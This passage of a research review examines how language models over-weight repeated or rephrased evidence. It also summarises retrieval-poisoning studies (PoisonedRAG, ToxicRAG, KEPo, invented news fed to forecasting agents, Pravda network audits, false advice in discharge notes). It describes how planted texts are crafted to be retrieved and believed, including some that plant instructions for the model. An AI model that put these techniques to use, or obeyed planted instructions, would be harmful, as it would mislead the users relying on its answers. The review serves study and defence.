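|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users named over a single table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 | Social media |

The top two rows have the same number of users making the same claim and differ only in how many times the table appears, but their results are almost 28 points apart. The top and bottom rows both show the table twice, and the second user in the top row adds only about four points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. An ideal reader would ignore the duplicate in the bottom row and treat the top two rows alike.

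When one table had a named source and the other had none, showing the unattributed table twice made most models prefer it. The effect was stronger when neither table had a source, so naming a source for the competing table partly offset the repetition.

Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it even once before, whether or not it is true. Repetition can override the credibility of the source in people too. The causes may differ, however. People usually see the repeated statement on separate occasions and may mistake its familiarity for truth, whereas these models received both copies together. The models also had to choose an answer immediately, without writing out reasoning that might have helped them identify the duplicate.

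### The same words in more records

Showing a table twice also adds text to the prompt. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) kept the words and their order the same and changed only how the prompt divided them into records, the separate entries in a list of search results.

The researchers presented four 40-word passages supporting the same answer either as four records or as one 160-word record. In some trials all four passages came from one document, so four records overstated the number of sources. In others they came from four separate sources, so one record understated it. The researchers used 66 debatable claims with evidence selected by people and 138 contentious questions with web pages. They measured how much probability each of four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) gave the supported answer rather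 than its opposite.

Splitting one document into four records raised that probability by 10.3 to 32.7 points, depending on the model and the material. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points.

Three more records also bring three more headers, labels and separators, which added 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt. To control for this, Liu and colleagues ran a version in which every prompt had six identically labelled slots and the same total length, and the passages filled either one slot or four. All 16 comparisons still went in the expected direction, and 12 were clearly above zero, but the effects shrank to 0.6 to 13.3 points. The extra headers and labels therefore probably account for much of the original effect.

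The direction of the effect was less predictable when the documents didn't share wording. For 48 pairs of invented products, the researchers restated one marketing brief in four genres and wrote four records based on separate sources, such as a laboratory test and service data. Presenting the marketing brief as four documents instead of one increased its influence by 9.7 to 27.4 points in three models but reduced it by 4.4 points in Mistral-7B. Merging the four independent records into one document reduced their influence in three models but increased it by 4.3 points in Qwen3-8B.

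The figure for Qwen3-8B is an average of two very different results. Keeping the independent records separate helped their side by 41 points when the records came in one order and hurt it by 50 points in the reverse order. Because the effect depends so heavily on order, we can't say that the model gives four sources a consistent weight.

To remedy this, Liu and colleagues propose grouping the records before the model sees them. The system removes exact copies, combines different passages from the same source, and passes on one record for each group. Combining passages keeps useful detail, since expanding a single record from 40 to 160 words of the same document raised the supported answer's probability by 2.9 to 29.8 points. The method guarantees that each group gets one entry in the prompt, but not how a model will respond to it.

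It also depends on knowing which records share a source. Software that looks for identical or nearly identical wording missed every link between the four versions of the marketing brief. A program that compares meanings found them, though these texts came from templates and were easier to match than ordinary web pages. Liu and colleagues also prove that text alone can't always show whether two records are independent, because two witnesses can write the same sentence independently or one can copy it from the other, and the pages will look identical either way.

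### Does rewording one document work better than adding others?

Exact copies are easy to remove, so rewordings of a single argument are a harder test of whether repetition sways a model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA to test this, a data set of 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages. In the main test, a model reads up to ten passages that all oppose its initial answer. They are either distinct passages from different pages or GPT-4o's rewordings of a single passage. The table gives the share of 200 randomly chosen questions on which each model changed its answer.

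| Model | Distinct passages (%) | Rewordings of one passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

All four models changed their answers more often after the rewordings than after the distinct passages, by 6 to 12 points. But when a model did change its answer, it took more rewordings, an average of 1.7 to 2.2 compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct passages. In Llama-3.1-70B, the distinct passages were more effective when there were only one or two, and the rewordings became more effective as the number of passages grew.

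Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus. The quality of the passages may also have contributed. Automated graders rated three-quarters of the passages in GroupQA as weak, and adding weak arguments to a good one could dilute it in a way that adding rewordings would not. The rewordings don't seem to have been more persuasive individually, since they did worse when there were only a few of them.

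The advantage of rewordings over distinct passages also shrank when the prompt began with one passage on each side. All the models then changed their answers less often, and in Llama-3.1-70B distinct passages had more influence than rewordings. In some of the smaller models, rewordings still sometimes had more influence.

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026) found that repetition barely changed accuracy, which seems to contradict these results. They gave four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 1,900 questions about fictional events and up to five documents per question, each containing enough information to answer it. With one document, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 72.1% with five copies of that document and 71.6% with five rewordings, but 87.8% with five documents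 from different genres, such as a news story, a blog and an encyclopedia entry. The other three models followed the same pattern.

The difference probably lies in the task, because three of the four models Ross and colleagues used were also among the 13 swayed by a repeated table. In the fictional questions, no document disputes the answer and the model has no prior belief about it, so it can fail only by missing or misreading the information, and a second copy doesn't help with that. In the other experiments, the repeated text conflicts with another table or with the model's initial answer. Repetition seems to make models favor one side of a dispute without helping them understand the content.

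For the same reason, the gain from different genres isn't evidence that the models give extra weight to independent confirmation. Given one document, the four models overall answered 80% of questions correctly when it was an encyclopedia entry but only 53% when it was a social media post, even though every document contained enough information to answer. Adding genres may have increased the chance that one of the documents was easy to follow.

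### Comparing answers with the exact posterior

None of these experiments has a correct probability to compare with the model's answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, supplied one by extending the kind of calculation used in the relay example. In each of 2,976 cases, two sources send three reports each about a yes-or-no fact, and every report has a 65% chance of being correct. The cases vary in the dependence between reports from the same source, measured as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is. At 0, the reports err independently even though they share a source, and at 1 they always agree. In the relay example, the correlation would be 0.39.

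The prompt states the prior, the reliability, the dependence and which reports share a source, so a model can calculate the exact posterior from the prompt alone. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of it in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports three such reports should count as, and how many Haiku counted them as. The errors are average squared distances from the exact posterior, so an error of 0.0312 corresponds to a typical miss of about 18 percentage points.

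| Dependence | Exact worth | Worth to Haiku | Haiku's error | Haiku's error when told to count each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

When the three reports were fully dependent and so worth only one, Haiku counted them as nearly three. Two older open models did worse, with Qwen2.5-32B counting them as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead tended to stay close to the prior, and at the two middle levels of dependence it counted three agreeing reports as less than one.

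These differences may reflect whether the models could reason before answering, rather than their size or quality. Opus and Sol reasoned first, while Shao and colleagues had switched reasoning off in Haiku and Luna. Haiku could still write out some working in its reply, which evidently helped a good deal. When it was told in a later run to give only the answer, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

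Telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source reduced error only in some conditions. The instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error at full dependence but tripled its error when the reports erred independently (a dependence of 0). Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so at a dependence of 0 they discarded good evidence, and their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, a typical miss of about 21 points. Luna, which seldom followed the instruction, improved slightly at the same level.

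A more careful note did less harm. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from a shared source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. In the four Claude and GPT models, this note raised the error by at most 0.0002, but it lowered the average error by at most 0.0017. Listing the reports under a heading for each source made about as little difference.

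Real documents seldom state as a number how much they depend on each other. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues replaced the number with a verbal level of dependence. Opus then matched the exact posterior in about a third of 998 cases and Sol in just over two-fifths, whereas both had matched it in every case when given the number. Without the number, they couldn't calculate the posterior exactly, so the drop isn't simply a failure. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones, not far above the correct 1.70.

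### Noticing a shared origin

A model usually has to work out for itself whether two reports share an origin, and then use that information. In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, changing the reports' source from one shared observation to separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points, however, in a more direct comparison between two speakers who each had their own observation and two who shared one.

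Those scenarios also included plain repetition of a report, which moved GPT-5.4's choices by only 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3, but moved GPT-6 Sol's by 23.0 points in the opposite direction. The strong effect of repeated tables on smaller models therefore doesn't reliably predict how a leading model will respond to a repeated report.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same problem in medicine, where several papers may report on a single trial. The model is asked to identify which of two added reports has a given relation to the evidence it already has and, in a separate request, to combine the old evidence with a new report. The researchers count it as an error when the model treats another report of the same trial as independent support. They also check that it still gives credit to a report of a different trial. Shao and colleagues cite the work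 as showing that models can recognize that reports share a trial without taking this into account.

### When it is reasonable to follow the majority

A majority is good evidence if its members are independent, about equally reliable, and right more often than not. If three such sources are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. Siding with two such sources against one is the best policy if the prior odds are even and there is no other evidence.

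One reliable source can outweigh several less reliable ones that agree with each other. Suppose a civil registry that is right 90% of the time disagrees with several social media accounts that are each right 60% of the time. The registry has a likelihood ratio of 9, and each account has a ratio of 1.5. Two independent accounts have a combined ratio of only 2.25, so the registry should outweigh them. It would take six independent accounts to outweigh the registry (1.5⁶ is about 11.4). If all six copied the same post, their combined ratio would be only 1.5, and the registry should still outweigh them.

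The models that sided with two social media users over the government agency stayed with the agency when both users' names appeared over one table. Treating each user as nearly as reliable as the agency could justify siding with the two users, but the models should then have done so in both cases. It also can't justify counting one user twice.

Sources that never copied from each other can still share mistakes, for example because they all used the same flawed survey. Shao and colleagues cite a formula that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985 for numerical estimates with equally large, normally distributed errors. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k estimates are worth

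k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. The nine agreeing experts in the experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj would be similarly weak evidence if they had all consulted the same handbook.

A reprint can add evidence if the editor checked the story first and would have dropped it had the check failed. The number of pages that repeat a claim doesn't show whether anyone checked it, and one person may have published many of them. A model that can't find out where ten agreeing pages got their information should usually give them more weight than one report but far less than ten independent reports.

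## How much can planted documents change the answers of a system that retrieves text?

Someone without access to a model can sometimes get it to repeat a false claim by planting a document, which means putting a false text where a retrieval system can find it. The text might go on an encyclopedia page, on a fake news site or in a company's shared files. In experiments, planted documents have changed anywhere from almost none to almost all of the targeted answers. Much of this variation comes from whether the system's search found the document, which has little to do with how well the model weighs evidence.

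### Retrieval and adoption

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identified two conditions that a planted document must meet to change an answer. Under the retrieval condition, the search component must rank the document among the few passages it passes to the model. Under the generation condition, the model must then adopt the document's false claim. A persuasive false report can fail the first condition if it matches the question too poorly for the search to find it, and a text that closely resembles the question can rank first but fail the second because it offers no false answer.

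The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Leaving aside cases where the model would have given that answer anyway, it is a product of two other rates:

attack success rate = share of questions where the search finds the document × share of those where the model adopts the claim

A planted document's success rate depends on how often the system retrieves it and how often the model then adopts its claim. If a system retrieves the document for 90% of questions and the model adopts the claim in 30% of those cases, the success rate is 27%. It is also 27% if the system retrieves the document for 30% of questions and the model adopts the claim in 90% of those cases. A study that reports only the 27% therefore doesn't show whether the model rejects most of the false documents it is given or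 accepts nearly all of them.

In one comparison, Zou and colleagues planted texts that only resembled the questions, which came from Google searches. These texts filled every place among the retrieved passages, but the model gave the false answer to only 3% of the questions. Another method used texts designed only to make a model give the false answer. It succeeded on 2% of the questions, because the search never found the texts.

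### Five passages per question

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Pan and colleagues studied how model-written misinformation affects question-answering systems. Zou and colleagues later tested a targeted attack. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets and chose a false answer for each question. A language model then wrote five short texts per question, designed to be retrieved for that question and to lead the system to the false answer. They added these texts to collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages.

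The attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets when Google's PaLM 2 was the answering model. The same system answered 70% to 83% of them correctly without the planted texts. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99% even when the researchers used no knowledge of the search component.

These results assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, that the question has a short factual answer, and that the attacker can add five texts to the collection. The attacker doesn't need to read the collection or send the model any queries. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 42 of 64 papers on attacks, the attacker mainly plants material before retrieval. The survey classes PoisonedRAG as an attack on questions fixed beforehand, but 31 of the 64 papers cover attacks with a broader target,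 such as any future question on a topic.

The number of planted texts, five, matters most because the system also retrieved five passages. On the Google questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually read five texts that agreed on the false answer and none that gave the right one. The 97% success rate shows that models will answer from their context even when it contradicts their training, but not that they prefer bad evidence to good, because they rarely had both. When Zou and colleagues made the system retrieve more than five passages, so that some had to be genuine, the success rate fell.

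### When correct passages compete

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen attacks on the original collections and on two enlarged versions with extra passages that support the correct answer. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make it refuse to answer. The benchmark also covers seven defences, most of which gave only partial protection.

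The table compares PoisonedRAG with an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), whose texts present the accepted answer as out of date. In both cases, GPT-4o mini answers the Google questions.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG: planted share of retrieved passages (%) | PoisonedRAG: success (%) | "Out of date" attack: planted share (%) | "Out of date" attack: success (%) |
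|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 62 | 95 | 88 |
| Some correct passages added | 48 | 11 | 40 | 50 |
| Many correct passages added | 19 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

In the middle row, PoisonedRAG's texts still filled almost half of the places, but the success rate had fallen by more than four-fifths, so poorer retrieval can't explain the whole drop. When the retrieved text also included correct passages, the model usually gave the answer they supported, and it answered 65% of the questions correctly.

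The other attack did much better with slightly fewer places, which suggests that the content of the texts made the difference. A passage that calls the usual answer obsolete gives the model a reason to discount the correct passages, which a passage that merely states a different answer does not. Old pages often carry outdated answers, so a careful reader would take such a statement seriously from a trustworthy source.

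According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, PoisonedRAG works only when its texts outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer, so a few planted texts can succeed among many irrelevant passages. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved fifty passages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the false answer to 67%, 87% and 64% of the questions in the three sets. Most of the other passages probably contained no answer at all. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that the original collection of Google questions usually yields only one correct passage among the top five, and that retrieving more adds mostly irrelevant text.

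Two of the seven attacks that aim at a false answer plant an instruction to the model instead of a claim about the world. They succeeded for 94% and 97% of the Google questions in the original collection. A model that follows an instruction in a retrieved page has a security problem, but it hasn't misjudged evidence, so these rates shouldn't count as measures of gullibility.

### One document per question

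In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants only one document, so it can't rely on outnumbering other documents. The planted document tells a story about how the accepted answer changed and attributes the new answer to several invented authorities. Across three question sets and four models, the attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of the questions, compared with 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one document per question.

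The two conditions explain the gap best on the MS MARCO question set, where the search returned at least one planted document for 88% of questions in the PoisonedRAG runs but only 66% in the ToxicRAG runs. Dividing the success rates by these figures suggests that the models adopted PoisonedRAG's claim in roughly 40% to 50% of the cases where the retrieved text could have included it, and ToxicRAG's in well over 90%. These estimates are rough, because the retrieval figures also count documents planted for other questions. Still, ToxicRAG's advantage clearly came from more persuasive documents, not higher-ranked ones.

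However, Lu and colleagues' collections were tiny. For the Google questions, they indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, whereas the full collection has 2.7 million. The planted document therefore competed with far fewer passages for retrieval than it would in practice. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run.

Invented authorities are credibility cues, so the result fits the earlier finding that the word "expert" can sway a model more than the name of a news site. But Lu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the invented authorities. Changing their number from 5 to 25 made little difference, and the researchers didn't test a version with none.

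### Retrieval from a graph

Some newer systems extract people, things and relationships from the collection and connect them in a graph, rather than passing retrieved text directly to the model. They then divide the graph into groups of related items and summarize each group. When a question arrives, a local search finds individual items that match it, and a global search ranks whole groups by their summaries.

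*KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieving from a graph built from the documents protects against older attacks, but much less against one designed for such graphs. The new attack uses an invented series of events to connect established facts to the false answer, so that the false claim joins the main body of the graph instead of remaining separate from it. The table gives average success rates over three question sets.

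| System | PoisonedRAG (%) | KEPo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Graph, local search | 40.1 | 72.2 |
| Graph, global search | 10.7 | 31.7 |

Chen and colleagues also report a conditional success rate, which counts only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. For KEPo with local search, this rate was 63.1%, compared with 72.2% for all questions, so some of the apparent success came from questions that the system did not answer correctly even before the attack.

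They attribute PoisonedRAG's weakness to retrieval, saying that its claims form small, isolated groups in the graph and that these groups rank low. This is plausible, particularly for global search, where a few false texts can hardly dominate the summary of a large group. But the comparison doesn't separately report how often the false claims were retrieved, so the models may instead have read them and rejected them.

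### One invented news article

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured retrieval and adoption separately, with recent models and a weaker attacker. They studied systems that search the news and then forecast an event. The attacker knows only the forecasting question, can publish one article, and has no access to the model, the search component or its queries.

The researchers wrote 183 questions about stock returns and took 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. For each period, they built an archive of 2,867 to 4,521 passages of real news from the preceding two weeks. For each question, a language model that was not being tested then wrote an article about an invented event that favoured one outcome. The stock articles contained no forecast and no price, so the forecaster had to work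 out what the event implied.

The researchers tested five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.7. When asked about twenty dated events from 2026 without any documents, each model answered "unknown" every time, so none could check the news against its training.

The main measure is reversal:

reversal = forecasts that moved to the article's side / forecasts that were on the other side without it

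Zhang and Stadie first put the article at the top of the five passages the model read, which removes retrieval from the test. Forecasts reversed 82% of the time on the stock questions and 74% on the others. On stocks, the rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. Forecasts reversed most often on politics and economics questions (88% and 83%) and least often on sports questions (51%). Far fewer reversed by chance. When the stock questions were run again without the article, 17% of forecasts reversed, as did 5% of market forecasts made without the article in context.

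Any new document might change a forecast, so the researchers also tested a genuine article from the same period in the same position. It changed the decision about a third as often as the invented article did, in 22% of stock forecasts compared with 64%, and in 17% of the market questions compared with 52%.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim causes most of the change, and the extra document only some of it. The control establishes this, but it doesn't show that models find false news more convincing than true news. The invented articles reported events chosen to settle the question, such as a $2.5 billion fine for the company concerned, while the genuine ones were news that the search had not already returned. A true report of a fine that large might have changed the forecasts just as much.

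### When the system does its own searching

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. They compared a system that searches once with reconstructions of two systems that companies run in production. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. In xAI's Grok system, eight independent runs each search and make a forecast, and the system reports the average forecast. The table shows how often each system retrieved the article and how often opposing forecasts then reversed.

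| Questions | Single search: retrieved (%) | Single search: reversed (%) | AIA: retrieved (%) | AIA: reversed (%) | Grok system: retrieved (%) | Grok system: reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17 | 33 | 88 | 33 | 90 | 41 |
| Sports | 23 | 16 | 88 | 22 | 85 | 26 |
| Politics | 33 | 31 | 98 | 63 | 97 | 74 |
| Economics | 28 | 30 | 89 | 46 | 83 | 57 |

The two production designs find the article in about 90% of runs because their agents try many different queries, and one query usually matches. Searching this way also helps the systems find genuine news.

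On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster have the same final rate of 33% for quite different reasons. Stock forecasts are often close to zero, so many change sides by chance. In the wider set of stock questions, the single-search system reversed 76% of opposing forecasts when it had found the article and 20% when it had not. With the article retrieved in 17% of runs, these rates predict

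0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20 = 0.30

which is close to the measured 33%. More than half of that total comes from runs in which the model never saw the article. In the AIA Forecaster, which nearly always retrieved the article, most of the reversals were due to it.

Reading more widely weakened the article's influence, but not with every model. Each agent in the AIA Forecaster reads about 22 passages instead of five. When the researchers made sure every agent saw the article, the system reversed 54% of opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for single searches by the same models. With Grok 4.20, the system reversed 96%, almost the same as a single call to that model.

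The retrieval figures may be higher than they would be in real use. An archive of a few thousand passages holds far less competing material than the web, and the reconstructions used the researchers' search tool instead of the companies' own. Zhang and Stadie didn't test live systems, because that would have meant publishing false financial news.

### Could the models tell that the article was invented?

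The forecasting prompt warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable and asked them to weigh it critically. Even so, the models relied on the invented event in 95% of the single-search forecasts and questioned it in only 6%. These figures come from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which classified the models' written explanations, including its own.

The researchers then showed every model except Grok 4.20 each passage alone, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The four models flagged 92% to 100% of the invented articles, but they also flagged 46% of the genuine passages. The false alarm rate ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

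A flag is only weak evidence that a passage was invented. Across the four models, 97.9% of invented passages were flagged, but so were 45.7% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. One passage in five in the test was invented, so only about 35% of the flagged passages were actually invented. If one passage in a hundred were invented, only about 2% of the flagged passages would be. A pass is much stronger evidence that a passage is genuine, because the models passed only 2% of the invented passages.

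The models did better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five was invented, they picked the right one in 94% of cases. They can therefore rank passages by how suspicious they look, even though they lack a reliable threshold for calling one false. It is unclear which cues they used. A language model wrote the invented articles, and each described a dramatic event, so the models could have identified them by their style or by how surprising they were. Neither cue would reliably separate false news from true.

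In 29% of the runs where the researchers had inserted the article into the context, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor mentioned a better clue in its explanation, which was that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. This resembles the workplace chats in which models called a statistic suspicious and then relied on it, except that here a rule also limited when the supervisor could act on its doubts.

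### Why average accuracy hides the harm

On the stock questions, the forecasters predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the invented article and 52% with it. These averages hide a difference between the questions where the article happened to favour the right outcome and those where it did not, so someone who monitored only the averages would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

| Direction favoured by the article | Questions | Accuracy without the article (%) | Accuracy with the article (%) |
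|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50 | 15 |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46 | 86 |
| All | 183 | 48 | 52 |

The attacker wrote the planted documents before the outcome was known and guessed right about half the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In effect, the attacker's guesses replaced the forecaster's own. Anyone who trades on those forecasts is making bets the attacker chose, and the attacker may have bet on the other side.

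The cancellation depends on the forecaster being no better than chance before the attack. If it had been right 70% of the time, replacing its forecasts with coin tosses would have cut its accuracy to about 50%, and the attack would have been visible in the average. Attacks on the factual questions in the PoisonedRAG experiments are also visible in the average, because the attacker always chooses a wrong answer.

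The effect was weaker for more distant events. In a separate test on 37 stocks, the article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days but 54% for the next thirty.

### Two articles that disagree

Zhang and Stadie also planted two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, expecting the forecasts to become too uncertain to use. The likelihood ratios of two equally strong, opposing reports cancel, so an ideal reader would return to roughly the original forecast.

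When given two opposed articles, the models picked a side. On the 41 questions tested, 68% of the original forecasts had been too small for a user to act on. That share fell to 30% with one article and was 31% with two opposed articles. With both articles, the forecasts followed the first article's direction 44% of the time, down from 86% when it appeared alone. Most explanations (83%) mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 examined expressed doubt about the direction.

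In one example, GLM-5.3 Flash was asked to forecast how far the shares of the chipmaker Texas Instruments would move in five days. It forecast a rise of 0.6% from the genuine news. The researchers then added one article about an invented supply contract and one about an invented antitrust suit. The model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract article came first and a fall of 6.5% when the suit article came first. This is an extreme case, since position made a difference of only about nine points on average and the content of the articles mattered more.

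In the AIA Forecaster, agents picked different sides and partly cancelled each other out. The share of forecasts that followed the first article fell from 79% to 53%, but the system was still more likely to make a definite forecast than with no invented articles.

### Is it an error to believe a plausible report?

A model that finds a report of a large fine in a news archive, and finds nothing that contradicts it, has good reason to change its forecast. Most such reports are true, and a forecaster that ignored them would be of little use. The model's reasoning can be sound even if the report turns out to be false.

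Reversal also requires less trust than it seems to. In one run about Disney, the Grok system's average forecast went from a rise of 1.4% to a fall of 2.4% after it found the article about the $2.5 billion fine. Suppose that a real fine would justify a forecast of −4%, and that p is the probability that the report is true. The best forecast is then

p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 1.4

which turns negative as soon as p exceeds 0.26. A reader who thought the report was probably false could still reasonably forecast a fall. The size of the change says more about trust than its direction does, and with these assumed figures a forecast of −2.4% would imply a p of about 0.70.

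Whether 0.70 is too high depends on what else the reader could have known. A fine that large would normally attract wide coverage. If the odds that such a report is true start at nine to one, and a real fine would have produced a second report in the archive nine times out of ten, then the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. That lowers the odds to 0.9 to one, or a probability of 0.47. But the Disney article carried the same date as the forecast, so other outlets had little time to follow. If a real fine would have produced a second report only half the time, the probability falls only to 0.82.

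A model that reads five passages from one search has no way to check whether other coverage exists, so missing this clue hardly counts as an error. Systems that search repeatedly can check, but they seldom give the result any weight. The response to the two opposed articles is a clearer error, because the order of the articles shouldn't affect the forecast, however trustworthy the archive is.

The models' errors are harder to justify on PoisonedRAG's questions, since the models could often answer correctly on their own, but even there a text could be reporting a real change since the training cutoff. Models should tell real updates from invented ones by their source and by whether anyone independent confirms them. None of the articles in the forecasting study named a real outlet, and Zhang and Stadie didn't vary the source, so their results can't show whether the models would have given the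 same story more weight under the name of a major news agency.

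## Do planted claims mislead chatbots in everyday use?

Zhang and Stadie planted false news only in a private archive. Other researchers and journalists have tested public chatbots, using falsehoods already in circulation or harmless ones they made up. In tests on the news, chatbots repeated a false claim in 5% to 35% of answers. Much of that variation comes from how the testers asked their questions and what they counted.

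### False advice in hospital notes

A planted claim can reach a chatbot without a web search if a user pastes in the document that contains it. For example, a doctor might ask a model to summarize a discharge note, which records a hospital stay and the advice for afterwards. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested how often 20 models accept false advice in such notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of text they used: real discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

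In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models given a neutral prompt accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases for discharge notes but only 8.9% for Reddit posts. The researchers had asked the models to look for medical errors. A doctor who wants a summary doesn't give that warning, so the models might miss more errors in ordinary use.

The 37-point gap combines the effect of the source's format with the effect of the claim's plausibility. Science-Based Medicine describes it as the same claims faring differently in two styles, but physicians made up the recommendations for the notes, whereas the Reddit myths were already in circulation. Models have probably been trained on many rebuttals of a popular myth and none of a newly invented line about milk. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to put the milk advice in a Reddit post and a Reddit myth in a discharge note.

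A cleaner test kept the claims the same and changed who endorsed them. The models accepted 32% of the false claims with a neutral prompt and 35% with a prompt citing a senior clinician's endorsement. With a prompt citing support from many people, acceptance fell almost 20 points below the neutral level, to about one in eight. The neutral prompt asked whether the text contained anything incorrect, while the clinician prompt asked whether the statement was correct, and that difference may explain some of the change in acceptance. The gap of more than 20 points between the two endorsements is better evidence that the models respond to a source. They treated popularity as a reason for doubt, which may be sensible if people mostly appeal to it when they lack better evidence.

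The test can't show whether this doubt was selective, because all the advice it scored was false. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of it, but only because it refused almost every question.

Dennstädt reports that GPT-4o did best of the usable models, accepting 10.6% of the false statements overall, while the small Gemma-3-4B accepted over 60%. Models with medical training often did worse than general ones. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

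### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged just 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the articles were meant for search engines and web crawlers rather than people. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network.

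NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, by asking neutrally whether it was true ("innocent"), by assuming it was true ("leading"), and by trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

A few months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions, asking each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, calculated from the paper's percentages.

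They attribute the links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Three of their questions concerned well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers (9%) linked to Pravda. The remaining five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as a supposed 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. These produced 20 links in 160 answers (13%).

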